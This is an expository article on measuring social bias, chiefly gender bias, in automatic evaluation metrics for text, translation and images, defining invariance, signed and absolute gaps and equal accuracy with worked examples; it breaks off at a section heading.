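# Social bias in the metrics that score generative models: how to test for it, and whether to remove it

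## How automatic metrics score text and images

An automatic evaluation metric gives a numerical score to the output of a generative model, an AI system that writes text or makes images. The score stands in for a person's judgement of quality, which would take more time to get. Translation researchers have relied on such metrics since the early 2000s, and developers of chatbots and image generators now rely on them too, often without anyone looking at the outputs. Older metrics count words, but many newer ones are themselves machine-learning models, and some of these score an output higher because it fits a stereotype.

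This fault is called social bias. It is a systematic difference in a metric's scores or errors that comes from the social group an output mentions or shows and that the task does not justify. The definition includes the task because some differences are correct. For example, if a photograph shows a woman, a caption that calls her a man should get a lower score.

*BERTScore is Unfair* (2022), the first systematic study of social bias in text metrics, contains an example that applies to most kinds of metric. The reference, the text that a metric compares an output with, is usually written by a human. In this example it is "The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help". One candidate output ends "because she needed help", and the other ends "because he needed help". The reference doesn't specify the nurse's gender, so neither candidate is better. Two outputs that differ only in the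 group they mention form a counterfactual pair. The output with "she" is the stereotyped one because people commonly expect nurses to be women.

### Counting shared words

BLEU, for many years the standard metric in machine translation, calculates the share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. It does this separately for runs of one, two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and applies a penalty if the candidate is shorter than the reference. For the candidate with "she", the shares are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 3/6, and the score after the penalty is about 0.59. The candidate with "he" has the same shares and score because neither pronoun occurs in the reference.

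*ROUGE* (2004), a package of measures for summaries, also counts overlap, but mainly as recall, which is how much of the reference appears in the candidate. Eight of the reference's ten words appear in the candidate with either pronoun, so the score is 0.8 in both cases.

*CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) scores image captions by weighting n-grams, giving less weight to those that appear in the captions of many images and more to rare ones. Each caption becomes a vector of these weights, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the candidate's vector and those of the references (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they share nothing). In the nurse example, CIDEr could score "she" and "he" slightly differently if one pronoun were rarer in the reference captions, because an unmatched rare word moves the candidate's vector further from the references. *Gender Biases in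 Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (Qiu, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a right answer. With the reference "a photo of a woman who is a doctor", the caption "a woman who is a doctor" scores 0.6065 and "a man who is a doctor" scores 0.3259. That gap is not bias, because the picture shows a woman.

### Learned metrics for text

Counting matching words underrates good paraphrases, which share few words with the reference. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". The BERTScore metric instead uses BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. For each word of the reference, BERTScore finds the candidate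 word with the most similar embedding, and the average of these similarities is the recall, R. Matching each candidate word to the most similar reference word and averaging in the same way gives the precision, P, and the final score is 2PR/(P + R). In the nurse example, the pronoun has no exact match in the reference, so it is paired with the word whose embedding is most similar, and that similarity makes up about a ninth of P. The pronoun also changes the embeddings of the words around it.

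*MoverScore* (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019) instead treats the comparison as a transport problem. Each word in the candidate has a weight, and all of this weight must be moved to the words in the reference. Each move is measured by the amount of weight times the distance between the two words' embeddings. The smallest possible total determines the score. A word's weight can be split among several others, which BERTScore's one-to-one matching does not allow.

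Unlike the previous two metrics, BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) learns from human ratings of quality. BERT processes the reference and candidate together and produces one summary vector v. The predicted rating is Wv + b, and training adjusts W, b and BERT's own parameters to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and human ratings. Many tasks have only thousands of human ratings, so the researchers first trained the model on about 6.5 million sentence pairs, which they made by corrupting Wikipedia text.

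*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) applies the same regression to translation and adds the source text as an input. One model encodes the source, candidate and reference separately, and a small network maps the products and differences of the three vectors to a rating. To score the nurse sentence, COMET would need a source sentence, for instance in Turkish, whose only third-person singular pronoun leaves the gender open. Some later metrics drop the reference and score a translation from its source alone, which translation researchers call quality estimation.

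A further approach asks how probable the text is. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, feed one text x to BART, a model trained to generate text from text, and add up the log probabilities of the words of the other text y, each given x and the words before it:

BARTScore = Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x may be the reference and y the candidate, or the reverse, and the usual score averages the two directions. Suppose that BART takes the reference as input and, after "The CEO helped the nurse because", assigns a probability of 0.2 to "she" and 0.1 to "he". At that word alone, the candidate with "she" would then score log 2, or about 0.69, higher than the candidate with "he".

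*BERTScore is Unfair* reports the following scores for the nurse pair. It rescaled each metric so that the lowest score on the test set became 0 and the highest became 100.

| Metric | Candidate with "she" | Candidate with "he" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 72.52 | 53.41 | 19.11 |
| MoverScore | 51.96 | 47.21 | 4.75 |
| BLEURT | 96.76 | 87.51 | 9.25 |
| BARTScore | 41.24 | 34.81 | 6.43 |

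This pair illustrates the problem, since two equally good sentences get clearly different scores, but one pair proves little about any of these metrics in general.

### Images, preferences and prompts

CLIPScore (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) measures how well a caption matches an image without using a reference caption. It is built on CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million captioned web images to give an image and its true caption similar vectors. For an image vector v and a caption vector c, the score is 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0). The factor of 2.5 spreads the values out, since the cosines rarely exceed 0.4. Qiu and colleagues show a photograph of a woman reading for which CLIPScore gives the correct caption 0.72 and the same caption 0.75 when it says "man" instead.

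Reward models learn from people who choose among or rank several outputs for the same prompt. Training pushes the score of a preferred output above the scores of the others. For chatbots, the outputs are written answers. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for images. PickScore learned from the choices of anonymous users of a web application. For ImageReward, annotators first rated each picture for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and then ranked the pictures on overall quality. The paper also counts CLIP-based scores as reward models, so the label depends as much on how people use a score as on how it was built.

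An LLM judge needs no special training. A user prompts a large language model to grade an output, or to choose the better of two, and takes the score from its reply. Given the nurse reference and both candidates, a fair judge would return a tie. The organisers of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, already use such prompts routinely. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) combines the grades of two LLMs with the scores of several learned metrics.

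### What people do with the scores

The oldest use of these metrics is to compare models. A research group averages a metric over a test set for each system and keeps the system with the best average. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore for this use by repeatedly drawing 100 systems from 10,000 artificial ones and recording how often the system with the best BERTScore was also the one human raters ranked first. Developers also use scores to filter training data, discarding images or captions below some threshold. Once a model is in use, they may generate several outputs and show the user only the one with the best score, which is called best-of-N selection.

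Scores can also steer the generator. In reinforcement learning, the metric serves as the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Abdel Magid and colleagues study a variant for images that leaves the generator's parameters unchanged. It adjusts the random noise from which a picture starts, step by step, to raise the score.

The same bias does different amounts of harm in these uses. If a metric always scores "she" 0.01 higher than "he" after "nurse", the difference nearly disappears in an average over a mixed test set. In best-of-N selection between two otherwise equal outputs, however, the one with "she" always wins. Using the metric as a training reward can be worse still, because the generator then learns to produce "she" without any selection. *BERTScore is Unfair* describes a slower route, in which text from models that won on a biased metric may enter the corpora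 that developers use to train later models.

### How a metric gains acceptance

Researchers trust a metric when its scores agree with human ratings, and they call this check meta-evaluation. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. A rank correlation, such as Spearman's or Kendall's, measures only how closely the two sets agree on the order of the items. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compares only three translation systems. For Fongbe, BLEU and the human raters ranked the systems in the same order, so Spearman's correlation was 1.0. For Hausa, BLEU ranked Claude first while the raters preferred GPT-4o, and that single swap lowered the correlation to 0.5.

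Kendall's version works on pairs. In the form that Rei and colleagues use, if the metric and the raters agree on the better translation in C pairs and fail to agree in D, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

so the share of pairs that the metric gets right is (1 + τ)/2. On English-to-German translations from 2019, BLEU reached 0.248 and the best version of COMET 0.427. In plainer terms, BLEU was right about 62% of the time and COMET about 71%, where coin-tossing would manage 50%.

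The human judgments that metrics are compared with vary in how carefully they are made. In the more careful schemes, trained annotators mark each error in a translation and grade its severity. Rei and colleagues count a major error as five minor ones and a critical error as ten. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) treats annotations of this type as the ground truth for judging metrics.

Learned metrics generally agree with human judgements better than older metrics do. On the WMT data for 2017, Sellam and colleagues report average Pearson correlations with human ratings of 0.475 for BLEU, 0.768 for the better version of BERTScore and 0.818 for BLEURT. Hessel and colleagues found that CLIPScore agreed with expert ratings of captions better than CIDEr did (Kendall's 0.512 against 0.439), even though only CIDEr used reference captions. More recently, *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*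 (2026) finds that the learned metrics COMET and MetricX still follow human judgements well despite having no Esperanto in the ratings they were trained on, while BLEU is close to chance for translation from Spanish into Esperanto. LLM judges have a more mixed record. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that large LLMs ranked whole systems well, but that older reference-based metrics did better on single segments of text.

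Good metrics can still disagree badly. In the preliminary WMT25 ranking, GPT-4.1's grades and the scores from xCOMET, a descendant of COMET, correlated at 0.436 for Czech-to-German translations and at −0.008 for English-to-Bhojpuri.

A correlation with human ratings can also hide bias because it is computed over all the test sentences together. If a metric's scores match the raters' judgments of fluency and accuracy, adding a small bonus for stereotyped pronouns could lower the correlation very little, especially if few sentences contain a pronoun whose gender the source doesn't specify. If the raters share the stereotype, the bonus might even raise the correlation.

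### Social bias and the other biases

The word "bias" has several older uses, most of which have nothing to do with social groups. Vedantam and colleagues note that ROUGE tends to reward long sentences because it mainly measures recall. The WMT25 organisers warn of a bias in their preliminary ranking towards systems that use quality estimation to choose among their own outputs, since these systems have in effect already optimised for the kind of score used to rank them. Statisticians call an estimate biased if it is wrong on average. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, is biased in this sense because it comes out too high when calculated from a small sample.

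These faults can become social bias if they affect some groups more than others. A word-counting metric penalises every departure from the reference, so if one group's name takes three words and another's takes one, the longer name may lower the score more. But a preference for length or familiar wording is not in itself a social bias, and reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other.

Learned metrics came under suspicion because they are built on pretrained models. By the time BERTScore and its successors were in wide use, studies had already shown that pretrained language models carry stereotypes about gender, race and religion. BERT learns its embeddings by predicting missing words from their surroundings. This training places "imported" near "foreign", and presumably also places "nurse" near "she". Because the metric's strength and its suspected bias come from the same training,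 it is doubtful that anyone can remove the bias without affecting the strength. CLIP learned from web captions, including whatever habits of description they contain. BLEURT, COMET and the reward models have a second possible source of bias in the human ratings and preferences they learned from. BLEU has neither source, but it also misses paraphrases, scoring "consumers prefer imported cars" below a sentence about travel.

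This raises the questions of how to test a metric for social bias and whether to correct any bias found. A high correlation with human ratings does not rule out bias. Correcting it may make the metric less accurate, and people do not always agree on what the unbiased score would be.

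## What it means for a metric to be biased

An unbiased metric would treat "she" and "he" equally in the nurse example but prefer "woman" to "man" for a photograph of a woman. A definition of bias therefore has to distinguish between inputs that show a person's group and inputs that don't. Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) make this distinction for quality estimation in translation in *Watching the Watchers*. They call a metric gender-biased if it systematically gives one gender form higher scores when no words in the source disclose the gender. They also call it biased if the source does disclose the gender and the metric misses the correct form more often for one gender than for the other.

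The word "systematically" can mean either that scores differ within single pairs or that the differences favour one side on average over many pairs. A metric can pass one of these tests and fail the other, so it is clearest to use three conditions.

### Three conditions

Let S(x, y) be the score that a metric gives to output y for input x. Here x stands for everything the metric receives besides the output, such as a reference, a source sentence, an image or a prompt. Take N counterfactual pairs whose inputs leave the group open. In pair i, let sᵢ be the stereotyped output and cᵢ its counterpart. The difference between their scores is

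dᵢ = S(xᵢ, sᵢ) − S(xᵢ, cᵢ)

Invariance requires that dᵢ = 0 in every pair. The absolute gap measures how far a metric is from this:

absolute gap = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |d_N|) / N

The condition of no stereotype direction is weaker. It allows differences within pairs as long as they cancel out on average, so that the signed gap is zero:

signed gap = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

A positive signed gap means that stereotyped outputs score higher on average than their counterparts, and a negative one means the reverse. Every metric that satisfies invariance has a signed gap of zero, but a metric with a signed gap of zero can still have a large absolute gap.

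Equal accuracy concerns the inputs that settle the group. Each of these has a right output and a wrong one that differ only in the group they mention. For a group g,

Acc(g) = the share of inputs about g for which S(x, right) > S(x, wrong)

Qiu and colleagues use this formula for captions, while Zaranis and colleagues report its complement, the error rate 1 − Acc(g). Both count a tie as a mistake, because a metric that scores the two outputs equally has failed to pick the right one. The condition requires the same accuracy for every group. For women and men, there are two usual ways to express a departure from it:

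accuracy gap = Acc(men) − Acc(women)

error ratio = (1 − Acc(women)) / (1 − Acc(men))

The ratio of two error rates can give a different impression from the difference between them. If a metric errs on 2% of inputs about women and 1% of inputs about men, the ratio is 2, but the difference is one mistake in a hundred. If it errs on 60% and 40%, the ratio is only 1.5, but the difference is twenty mistakes in a hundred. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) warns that ratios exaggerate a difference when both rates are very low and play it down when both are very high. A ratio therefore means little unless the two rates appear next to it.

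In all these formulas, the two outputs being compared share the same input. This matters most for reward models. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual training objective for a reward model depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to one prompt. Adding 5 to every score under that prompt would leave the objective unchanged. So if a response to a woman's question scores 5 points less than a response to the same question from a man, the two prompts may just have different baselines. Scoring both responses under one prompt removes this uncertainty.

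No learned metric is likely to meet any of the conditions exactly, since changing a word nearly always changes the score a little, so researchers need a threshold. Qiu and colleagues count a metric as biased for a concept, such as a profession, if its accuracies for women and men differ significantly (p < 0.05). This rules out differences that chance could easily produce, but it doesn't measure how large a difference is. Czarnowska and colleagues note that even a very subtle difference can be statistically significant.

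### An invented example

Suppose three metrics score sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. The stereotyping metric adds points for "she" after "nurse" and for "he" after "plumber". The male-favouring metric adds points for "he" everywhere. The gender-blind metric replaces every gendered word with one neutral symbol before scoring. Here are their scores for the "she" and "he" versions, given four references that leave the gender open.

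| Occupation | Stereotyping metric (she / he) | Male-favouring metric (she / he) | Gender-blind metric (she / he) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 80 / 74 | 72 / 78 | 76 / 76 |
| Secretary | 78 / 74 | 73 / 77 | 75 / 75 |
| Plumber | 70 / 76 | 70 / 76 | 74 / 74 |
| Pilot | 72 / 76 | 72 / 76 | 75 / 75 |
| Absolute gap | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Signed gap | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the metrics also judge 40 inputs that make the gender clear. The next table shows how many times each metric scores the correct output higher.

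| Inputs (10 of each kind) | Stereotyping metric | Male-favouring metric | Gender-blind metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who are nurses | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Women who are plumbers | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Men who are nurses | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Men who are plumbers | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Accuracy for women | 75% | 70% | 0% |
| Accuracy for men | 75% | 90% | 0% |
| Error ratio | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The stereotyping metric fails invariance and has a clear stereotype direction. It still satisfies equal accuracy, because its extra mistakes on women who are plumbers and men who are nurses balance when all occupations are pooled. Among nurses alone, though, it gets four men in ten wrong but only one woman in ten. Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating accuracy separately for each profession, activity and object.

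The male-favouring metric has a signed gap of zero, even though "he" wins in all four pairs. Its bonus for "he" goes against the stereotype for nurses and secretaries and with it for plumbers and pilots, so the differences cancel. This metric has no preference for stereotypes, but it is biased towards men. The average of the "he" score minus the "she" score would reveal this bias, because it is 5. The same average is zero for the stereotyping metric.

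Real scores can behave the same way. *BERTScore is Unfair* gives four example pairs, in which BERTScore favors "she" by 31.27 points for a clerk and 19.11 for a nurse, and "he" by 20.46 for a chief and 26.56 for a manager. The average advantage of "she" is only 0.84, whereas the signed gap is 24.35. The pairs were chosen as illustrations, so they are weak evidence about BERTScore in general, but they show how much the result depends on which score is subtracted from which.

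The gender-blind metric passes invariance, has no stereotype direction, and passes equal accuracy because it is equally inaccurate for every group. But it can't detect the error when a caption calls a woman a man. A metric must therefore be accurate as well as meet the three conditions. Otherwise, a metric that ignored the text entirely would count as the fairest. This problem occurs in practice, as Zaranis and colleagues found language models that look nearly unbiased as judges largely because they miss gender differences.

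### Absolute or signed?

*BERTScore is Unfair* defines the social bias of a metric as its absolute gap and defends the choice in an appendix. Suppose a metric scores the stereotyped candidate higher in half of the pairs and the other candidate higher in the rest. This metric could count as fair by the signed gap, but in every pair it gives one of two equally good candidates too low a score. The researchers don't accept that opposite errors make up for each other. But they call the signed gap a useful complement and report both figures for gender. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

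| Metric | Absolute gap | Signed gap | Share of the total difference that favours stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 27.08 | 7.92 | 65% |
| MoverScore | 13.24 | 1.67 | 56% |
| BARTScore | 9.47 | 3.54 | 69% |
| PRISM | 7.13 | 1.31 | 59% |
| BERTScore | 6.99 | 4.43 | 82% |
| chrF | 1.23 | 0.15 | 56% |

PRISM, like BARTScore, works with the probability of a text, and chrF counts shared runs of characters. To get the last column, let P be the part of the absolute gap that comes from pairs in which the stereotyped candidate scored higher, and let Q be the rest. The absolute gap is then P + Q and the signed gap is P − Q. Adding them gives 2P, so the share is

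P / (P + Q) = (absolute gap + signed gap) / (2 × absolute gap)

For MoverScore this is 14.91 / 26.48, or 56%, where 50% would mean no lean at all.

The two gaps rank the metrics differently, although BLEURT is worst on both. BERTScore has the smallest absolute gap of the five learned metrics but the second-largest signed gap, because when its score changes with the pronoun, the change is mostly in the stereotyped direction. MoverScore's changes are nearly twice as large, but they go in both directions, and its signed gap of 1.67 may be partly chance. The test has 396 gender pairs, and with differences averaging 13 points in size, the standard error of the signed gap must be at least 0.66. MoverScore's signed gap is therefore at most about two and a half standard errors from zero.

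Neither gap shows how many pairs are affected. A signed gap of 5 could come from a lean of 5 points in every pair, or from a lean of 50 points in a tenth of them and none in the rest. Gap sizes are also hard to compare between metrics, because the rescaling depends on each metric's extreme scores. One unusually low score widens the range and makes all the gaps look smaller. The percentages in the last column avoid this problem because rescaling changes both gaps by the same factor.

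The case for using the absolute gap is strongest when a score decides whether a single output is kept. In best-of-N selection, a sentence about a female plumber that loses by 13 points is discarded, even if a sentence about a female pilot wins by 13 points elsewhere. Whether the gaps cancel out also depends on which pairs are in the test. With other occupations, the same metric might clearly favor one gender.

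But the absolute gap includes a lot that has nothing to do with stereotypes. The chrF metric compares only spelling, so its absolute gap of 1.23 cannot reflect stereotypes about occupations. Its signed gap is close to zero (0.15), as it should be. A learned metric would presumably also give slightly different scores to "on Tuesday" and "on Wednesday" when the reference mentions no day, which would not be social bias. To interpret an absolute gap, it would help to know how much the same metric's scores change after harmless substitutions like this one.

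The absolute gap shows how much a gendered word can change a score, and the signed gap shows whether the change tends to favour the stereotype. Showing that a metric favours stereotypes therefore requires the signed gap. On that measure, the learned metrics still look worse than chrF, but by much less than their absolute gaps suggest.

### Counterfactual fairness and group fairness

The dispute is an instance of an older one. Czarnowska and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on social bias in language technology and sorted the measures into two families. Measures of counterfactual fairness test whether an individual would have been treated the same as a member of another group. Measures of group fairness test whether some statistic, such as an error rate, is the same for all groups.

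The counterfactual idea has an exact form, which Demir and colleagues take from a 2017 paper by Kusner and others:

Pr(Ŷₐ = o | Z = z, A = a) = Pr(Ŷₐ′ = o | Z = z, A = a)

Here A is the protected attribute, such as gender, Z is everything else observed, and Ŷₐ is the prediction that would result if the attribute had the value a. The equation requires that, for a person whose attribute is a, every outcome o have the same probability as it would if that person's attribute had been a′. Most metrics always return the same score for the same text, so each of these probabilities is 0 or 1, and the equation reduces to invariance, meaning that the two scores must be equal.

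Equal accuracy belongs to the group family. A well-known relative is equalized odds, which requires a classifier to have the same rates of true and false positives in every group. The signed gap is harder to place, because it uses counterfactual pairs. Czarnowska and colleagues build their measures from a score for a set of examples and a function that compares such scores. A counterfactual measure compares the groups within each example and then averages the results. A group measure first computes one score for each group and then compares those. With absolute differences, the order matters. With plain subtraction it doesn't, since an average of differences equals the difference of the averages:

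signed gap = average score of all sᵢ − average score of all cᵢ

The signed gap is a group measure even though it is computed from pairs, because the pairs only ensure that the two sets of sentences are otherwise alike. *BERTScore is Unfair* uses the absolute gap, which amounts to choosing fairness to individual outputs over parity between groups. Czarnowska and colleagues don't say which is better, but they recommend including at least one signed measure, because only signed measures reveal the direction of a bias. Of the 15 measures they tested, all of which can handle more than two groups, only two were signed.

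With more than two groups, a single figure can also hide who is affected. Suppose a metric scores sentences about one of six religions 6 points too low and treats the other five alike. Six groups make 15 pairs, and the scores differ in five of them, so the average absolute difference is 5 × 6 / 15 = 2 points. This average understates the 6-point error and doesn't show which religion it affects. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore advise reporting results for each group wherever possible.

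### "The doctor" in Italian

The conditions assume that one can tell whether an input leaves the group unspecified, and that the two members of a pair are equally good. Both assumptions can be doubtful in translation. English "The doctor was late" can become "Il dottore era in ritardo" or "La dottoressa era in ritardo", and Italian grammar requires the translator to choose. The source gives no gender, so invariance requires equal scores. *FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured the ratio of feminine to masculine scores for translations of such sentences. For Italian, the ratios of five existing metrics ranged from 0.926 to 0.982, where 1 means equal scores.

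Those ratios are close to 1, but this is hard to interpret because a score ratio depends on where the scale begins. If the feminine version scores 0.78 and the masculine one 0.80, the ratio is 0.975. If hardly any translation scores below 0.70 and we measure from there instead, the same scores become 0.08 and 0.10, and the ratio is 0.8. The difference between the scores would be easier to interpret, ideally reported with the usual spread of the metric's scores.

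One can also object that the two translations aren't equally good. Some speakers use "il dottore" for a woman too, whereas "la dottoressa" is wrong if the doctor is a man, so the masculine form may be safer. But if readers picture a man when they read "il dottore", the masculine translation misleads them about as much as the feminine one would.

In Icelandic the objection is much stronger. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) criticises GAMBIT+, a test set of translation pairs in 11 languages that are supposed to differ only in grammatical gender. Icelandic has few such pairs, because masculine nouns generally serve for people of any gender. In an earlier count of 394 occupation terms, 381 were masculine. A language model wrote the translations for GAMBIT+, and where Icelandic had no feminine form it sometimes invented one. For "professor",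 which has no feminine form, the pair differs only in the titles "Herra" and "Frú" (Sir and Mrs), which modern Icelandic rarely uses. A metric should score an invented word lower than a real one, but a metric that did so would fail invariance on these pairs. Requiring invariance only makes sense for pairs that a competent speaker has accepted as equally good.

Whether an input settles the gender can also depend on how much of the text the metric receives. If the previous sentence was "She had been at the hospital all night", the doctor's gender is settled only when the input includes that sentence. Zaranis and colleagues test the same sentences with and without such context. A metric that doesn't receive the context can't be expected to find the right form, so the fair test for it is invariance.

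*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2026) proposes that translation models meet a similar standard, being confident when only one translation is correct and uncertain when the input is ambiguous. For a metric like BARTScore, this comes close to invariance, since equal probabilities for the two forms produce equal scores.

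### Should a neutral translation score higher?

A translator can often avoid choosing a gender. "The doctors" could become "il personale medico" (the medical staff), which specifies no gender. Zaranis and colleagues argue that when the source leaves gender open, metrics should ideally score neutral translations above gendered ones, because neutral translations are inclusive and keep the meaning. They accept equal scores as the minimum. Jang and colleagues likewise aim for a ratio of neutral to gendered scores above 1. On their Italian test, the five existing metrics had ratios between 0.944 and 0.980, so none reached even equal scores.

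None of the three conditions implies that neutral translations should score higher. If "il dottore" and "la dottoressa" are both fully acceptable, a neutral version can at best match them. Ranking it higher requires the further assumption that stating a gender the source doesn't state is a small translation error. That assumption is reasonable, since translators try not to add information, but it is a view about translation more than about fairness. The neutral "il personale medico" is also vaguer than the English, because medical staff include nurses. And neutral versions often need more than a small edit, as Zaranis and colleagues admit, so it is hard to know whether the neutrality or the rephrasing caused a lower score.

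*FairQE* mixes up the two standards. It estimates a metric's bias on an ambiguous sentence as the difference between the highest and lowest scores the metric gives to the feminine, masculine and neutral versions. A metric that ranks the neutral version first therefore counts as biased, even though the paper's own evaluation rewards that ranking. Requiring equal scores only for the feminine and masculine versions, and judging the neutral version separately on its accuracy and fluency, would avoid the contradiction.

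### Photographs and prompts

For captions of a photograph that shows a person's gender, the right standard is equal accuracy, not invariance.

A photograph may reveal less about a person's gender than it seems to, however. Qiu and colleagues say that their labels describe gender expression, meaning how a person presents, not biological sex or gender identity. A mask may also hide any sign of a welder's gender, in which case the picture doesn't show which group the welder belongs to and invariance applies. The accuracy formula also doesn't cover the caption "a person who is welding", which is correct whatever the welder's gender but less specific. If the picture clearly shows a woman, a metric might reasonably score that caption a little below "a woman who is welding" and far above "a man who is welding".

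Written prompts need the same sorting. Demir and colleagues require a language model to respond the same way to two versions of a prompt only if the group mentioned doesn't matter to the task. They collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in race or gender and labelled each pair by whether the correct answer depends on that difference. The correct answer to a question about hormone doses may differ for a woman and a man, but the answer to one about mending a bicycle doesn't. A metric that ignored the patient's sex when scoring the hormone answers would again be a blind metric, and it would be dangerous to use.

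### A skewed set of acceptable images

Suppose a user asks an image generator for "a nurse" a hundred times and gets a hundred women. No single picture is wrong, since many nurses are women and the prompt leaves the gender open, but the set as a whole is biased. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that one translation of a gender-ambiguous occupation may not be biased, but a repeated link between a profession and a gender is.

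No metric that scores images one at a time can express this fault, and a little algebra shows why. Let p be the share of women in the set, w the average score of the pictures of women and m that of the pictures of men. The average score of the whole set is

p × w + (1 − p) × m

If the metric satisfies invariance and the pictures are equally good, w equals m, and the average is the same for every p. A hundred pictures of women then score as well as fifty of women and fifty of men. If w and m differ, the average is highest when all the pictures show the gender with the higher score. In either case, a mixed set never scores higher than both one-sided sets.

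Detecting the skew requires a score for the set, such as the difference between p and some target share q. The difficulty is choosing q, which could be one half or the share of women among real nurses. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) uses labour statistics. The study translates sentences about occupations from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French. It then compares the share of feminine and masculine translations for each occupation with the workforce of the Basque Country. One of its measures is the Pearson correlation between the two, which can be high even when the system exaggerates the differences between occupations. For example, if women make up 30%, 50% and 70% of three occupations and the translations are feminine in 0%, 50% and 100% of cases, the correlation is 1. The study also compares the frequencies with a reference distribution,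 which would reveal the exaggeration.

In the Fréchet Inception Distance, the choice of real images determines q. If nearly all the real photographs of nurses show women, a gender-balanced set of generated images of nurses may score worse because it is balanced.

Scores for single images still affect the skew when developers use them to choose which images to show. Suppose that 70% of the nurses a generator depicts are women, and that a developer shows users the best-scoring picture out of four. If the metric satisfies invariance and the pictures of women and men are equally good, about 70% of the pictures shown will still be of women. If the metric gives women a bonus larger than any difference in quality, users will see a man only when all four pictures show men, which happens about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴).

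## Tests of text and translation metrics

To test a metric for social bias, researchers need inputs where only the social group can explain a difference in scores. They have built such inputs from single words, image captions, sentence pairs and professional translations.

### Associations between words

The implicit association test measures how quickly people respond to pairs of concepts, such as "insect" and "unpleasant". Psychologists take a quicker response as a sign of a stronger association. In 2017 computer scientists adapted the test to word embeddings, replacing reaction time with the similarity of two vectors. In *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Gao and Wan (2022) adapted it to metrics, using the score that a metric gives when one word is the output and the other is the reference.

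A test for the stereotype that men have careers and women have families needs four lists: career words ("executive", "professional"), family words ("home", "children"), male names ("John", "Paul") and female names ("Amy", "Lisa"). Some metrics give a different score when the output and the reference change places, so Gao and Wan average the two scores. If M(x, y) is the metric's score for output x and reference y, then

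S(x, y) = (M(x, y) + M(y, x)) / 2

For each career or family word t, they calculate how much closer it is to the male names than to the female ones:

r(t) = average of S(t, male name) − average of S(t, female name)

The effect size compares the two lists of words:

d = (average r of career words − average r of family words) / standard deviation of r over all the words

A positive d, which can reach about 2, means that the metric links men with careers and women with families. Gao and Wan test whether chance could explain the result by randomly regrouping the words into two lists of the same length and recording how often the difference is at least as large as the original one.

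When the word lists are short, even a large d can arise by chance. Suppose that r is 0.03 and 0.01 for two career words, and −0.01 and −0.03 for two family words. The averages are 0.02 and −0.02, the standard deviation is about 0.022, and d is about 1.8, which is very large. There are only six ways to split four words into two such lists, and one of them is the real split, so p cannot be lower than 1/6.

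Gao and Wan ran each test on single words and on simple sentences such as "This is John". Here are some of the effect sizes for sentences, where "ns" means not significant (p > 0.01).

| Test | BARTScore | BLEURT | BERTScore | MoverScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.64 | 1.36 | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 0.96 | 1.23 | 0.37 ns | 1.17 |
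| Words like "man" and "girl", career and family | 0.05 ns | 0.27 ns | 0.10 ns | 0.17 ns |
| Male and female names, mathematics and arts | 1.69 | 1.30 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| European and African American names, pleasant and unpleasant (list 1) | 0.04 ns | 0.68 | 0.11 ns | −0.08 ns |
| The same with other names and words (list 2) | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.19 ns | 0.07 ns |

The flower test shows that the method picks up ordinary associations. Most of the metrics also link male names with careers, and all four link them with mathematics. But the career effect nearly disappears when "man" and "girl" replace the names, and BARTScore's racial effect is either absent or large depending on the list. BLEU and ROUGE show effects close to zero on all the tests because the sentences being compared share only the words "This is".

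Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, consider association tests weak evidence of harm. A hiring system that overlooks qualified women is obviously harmful, but it is unclear what harm, if any, follows from male names lying closer to "career" than female names do. They cite research in which the embedding test did not correlate with bias in practical tasks. Gao and Wan's version is a little closer to practice because it uses a metric's scores instead of its internal vectors. Still, nobody uses a metric to compare "This is John" with "This is an executive". The results are a reason to suspect the learned metrics, but we can't infer from them how the metrics would score a real caption.

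### Swapping gender in captions and summaries

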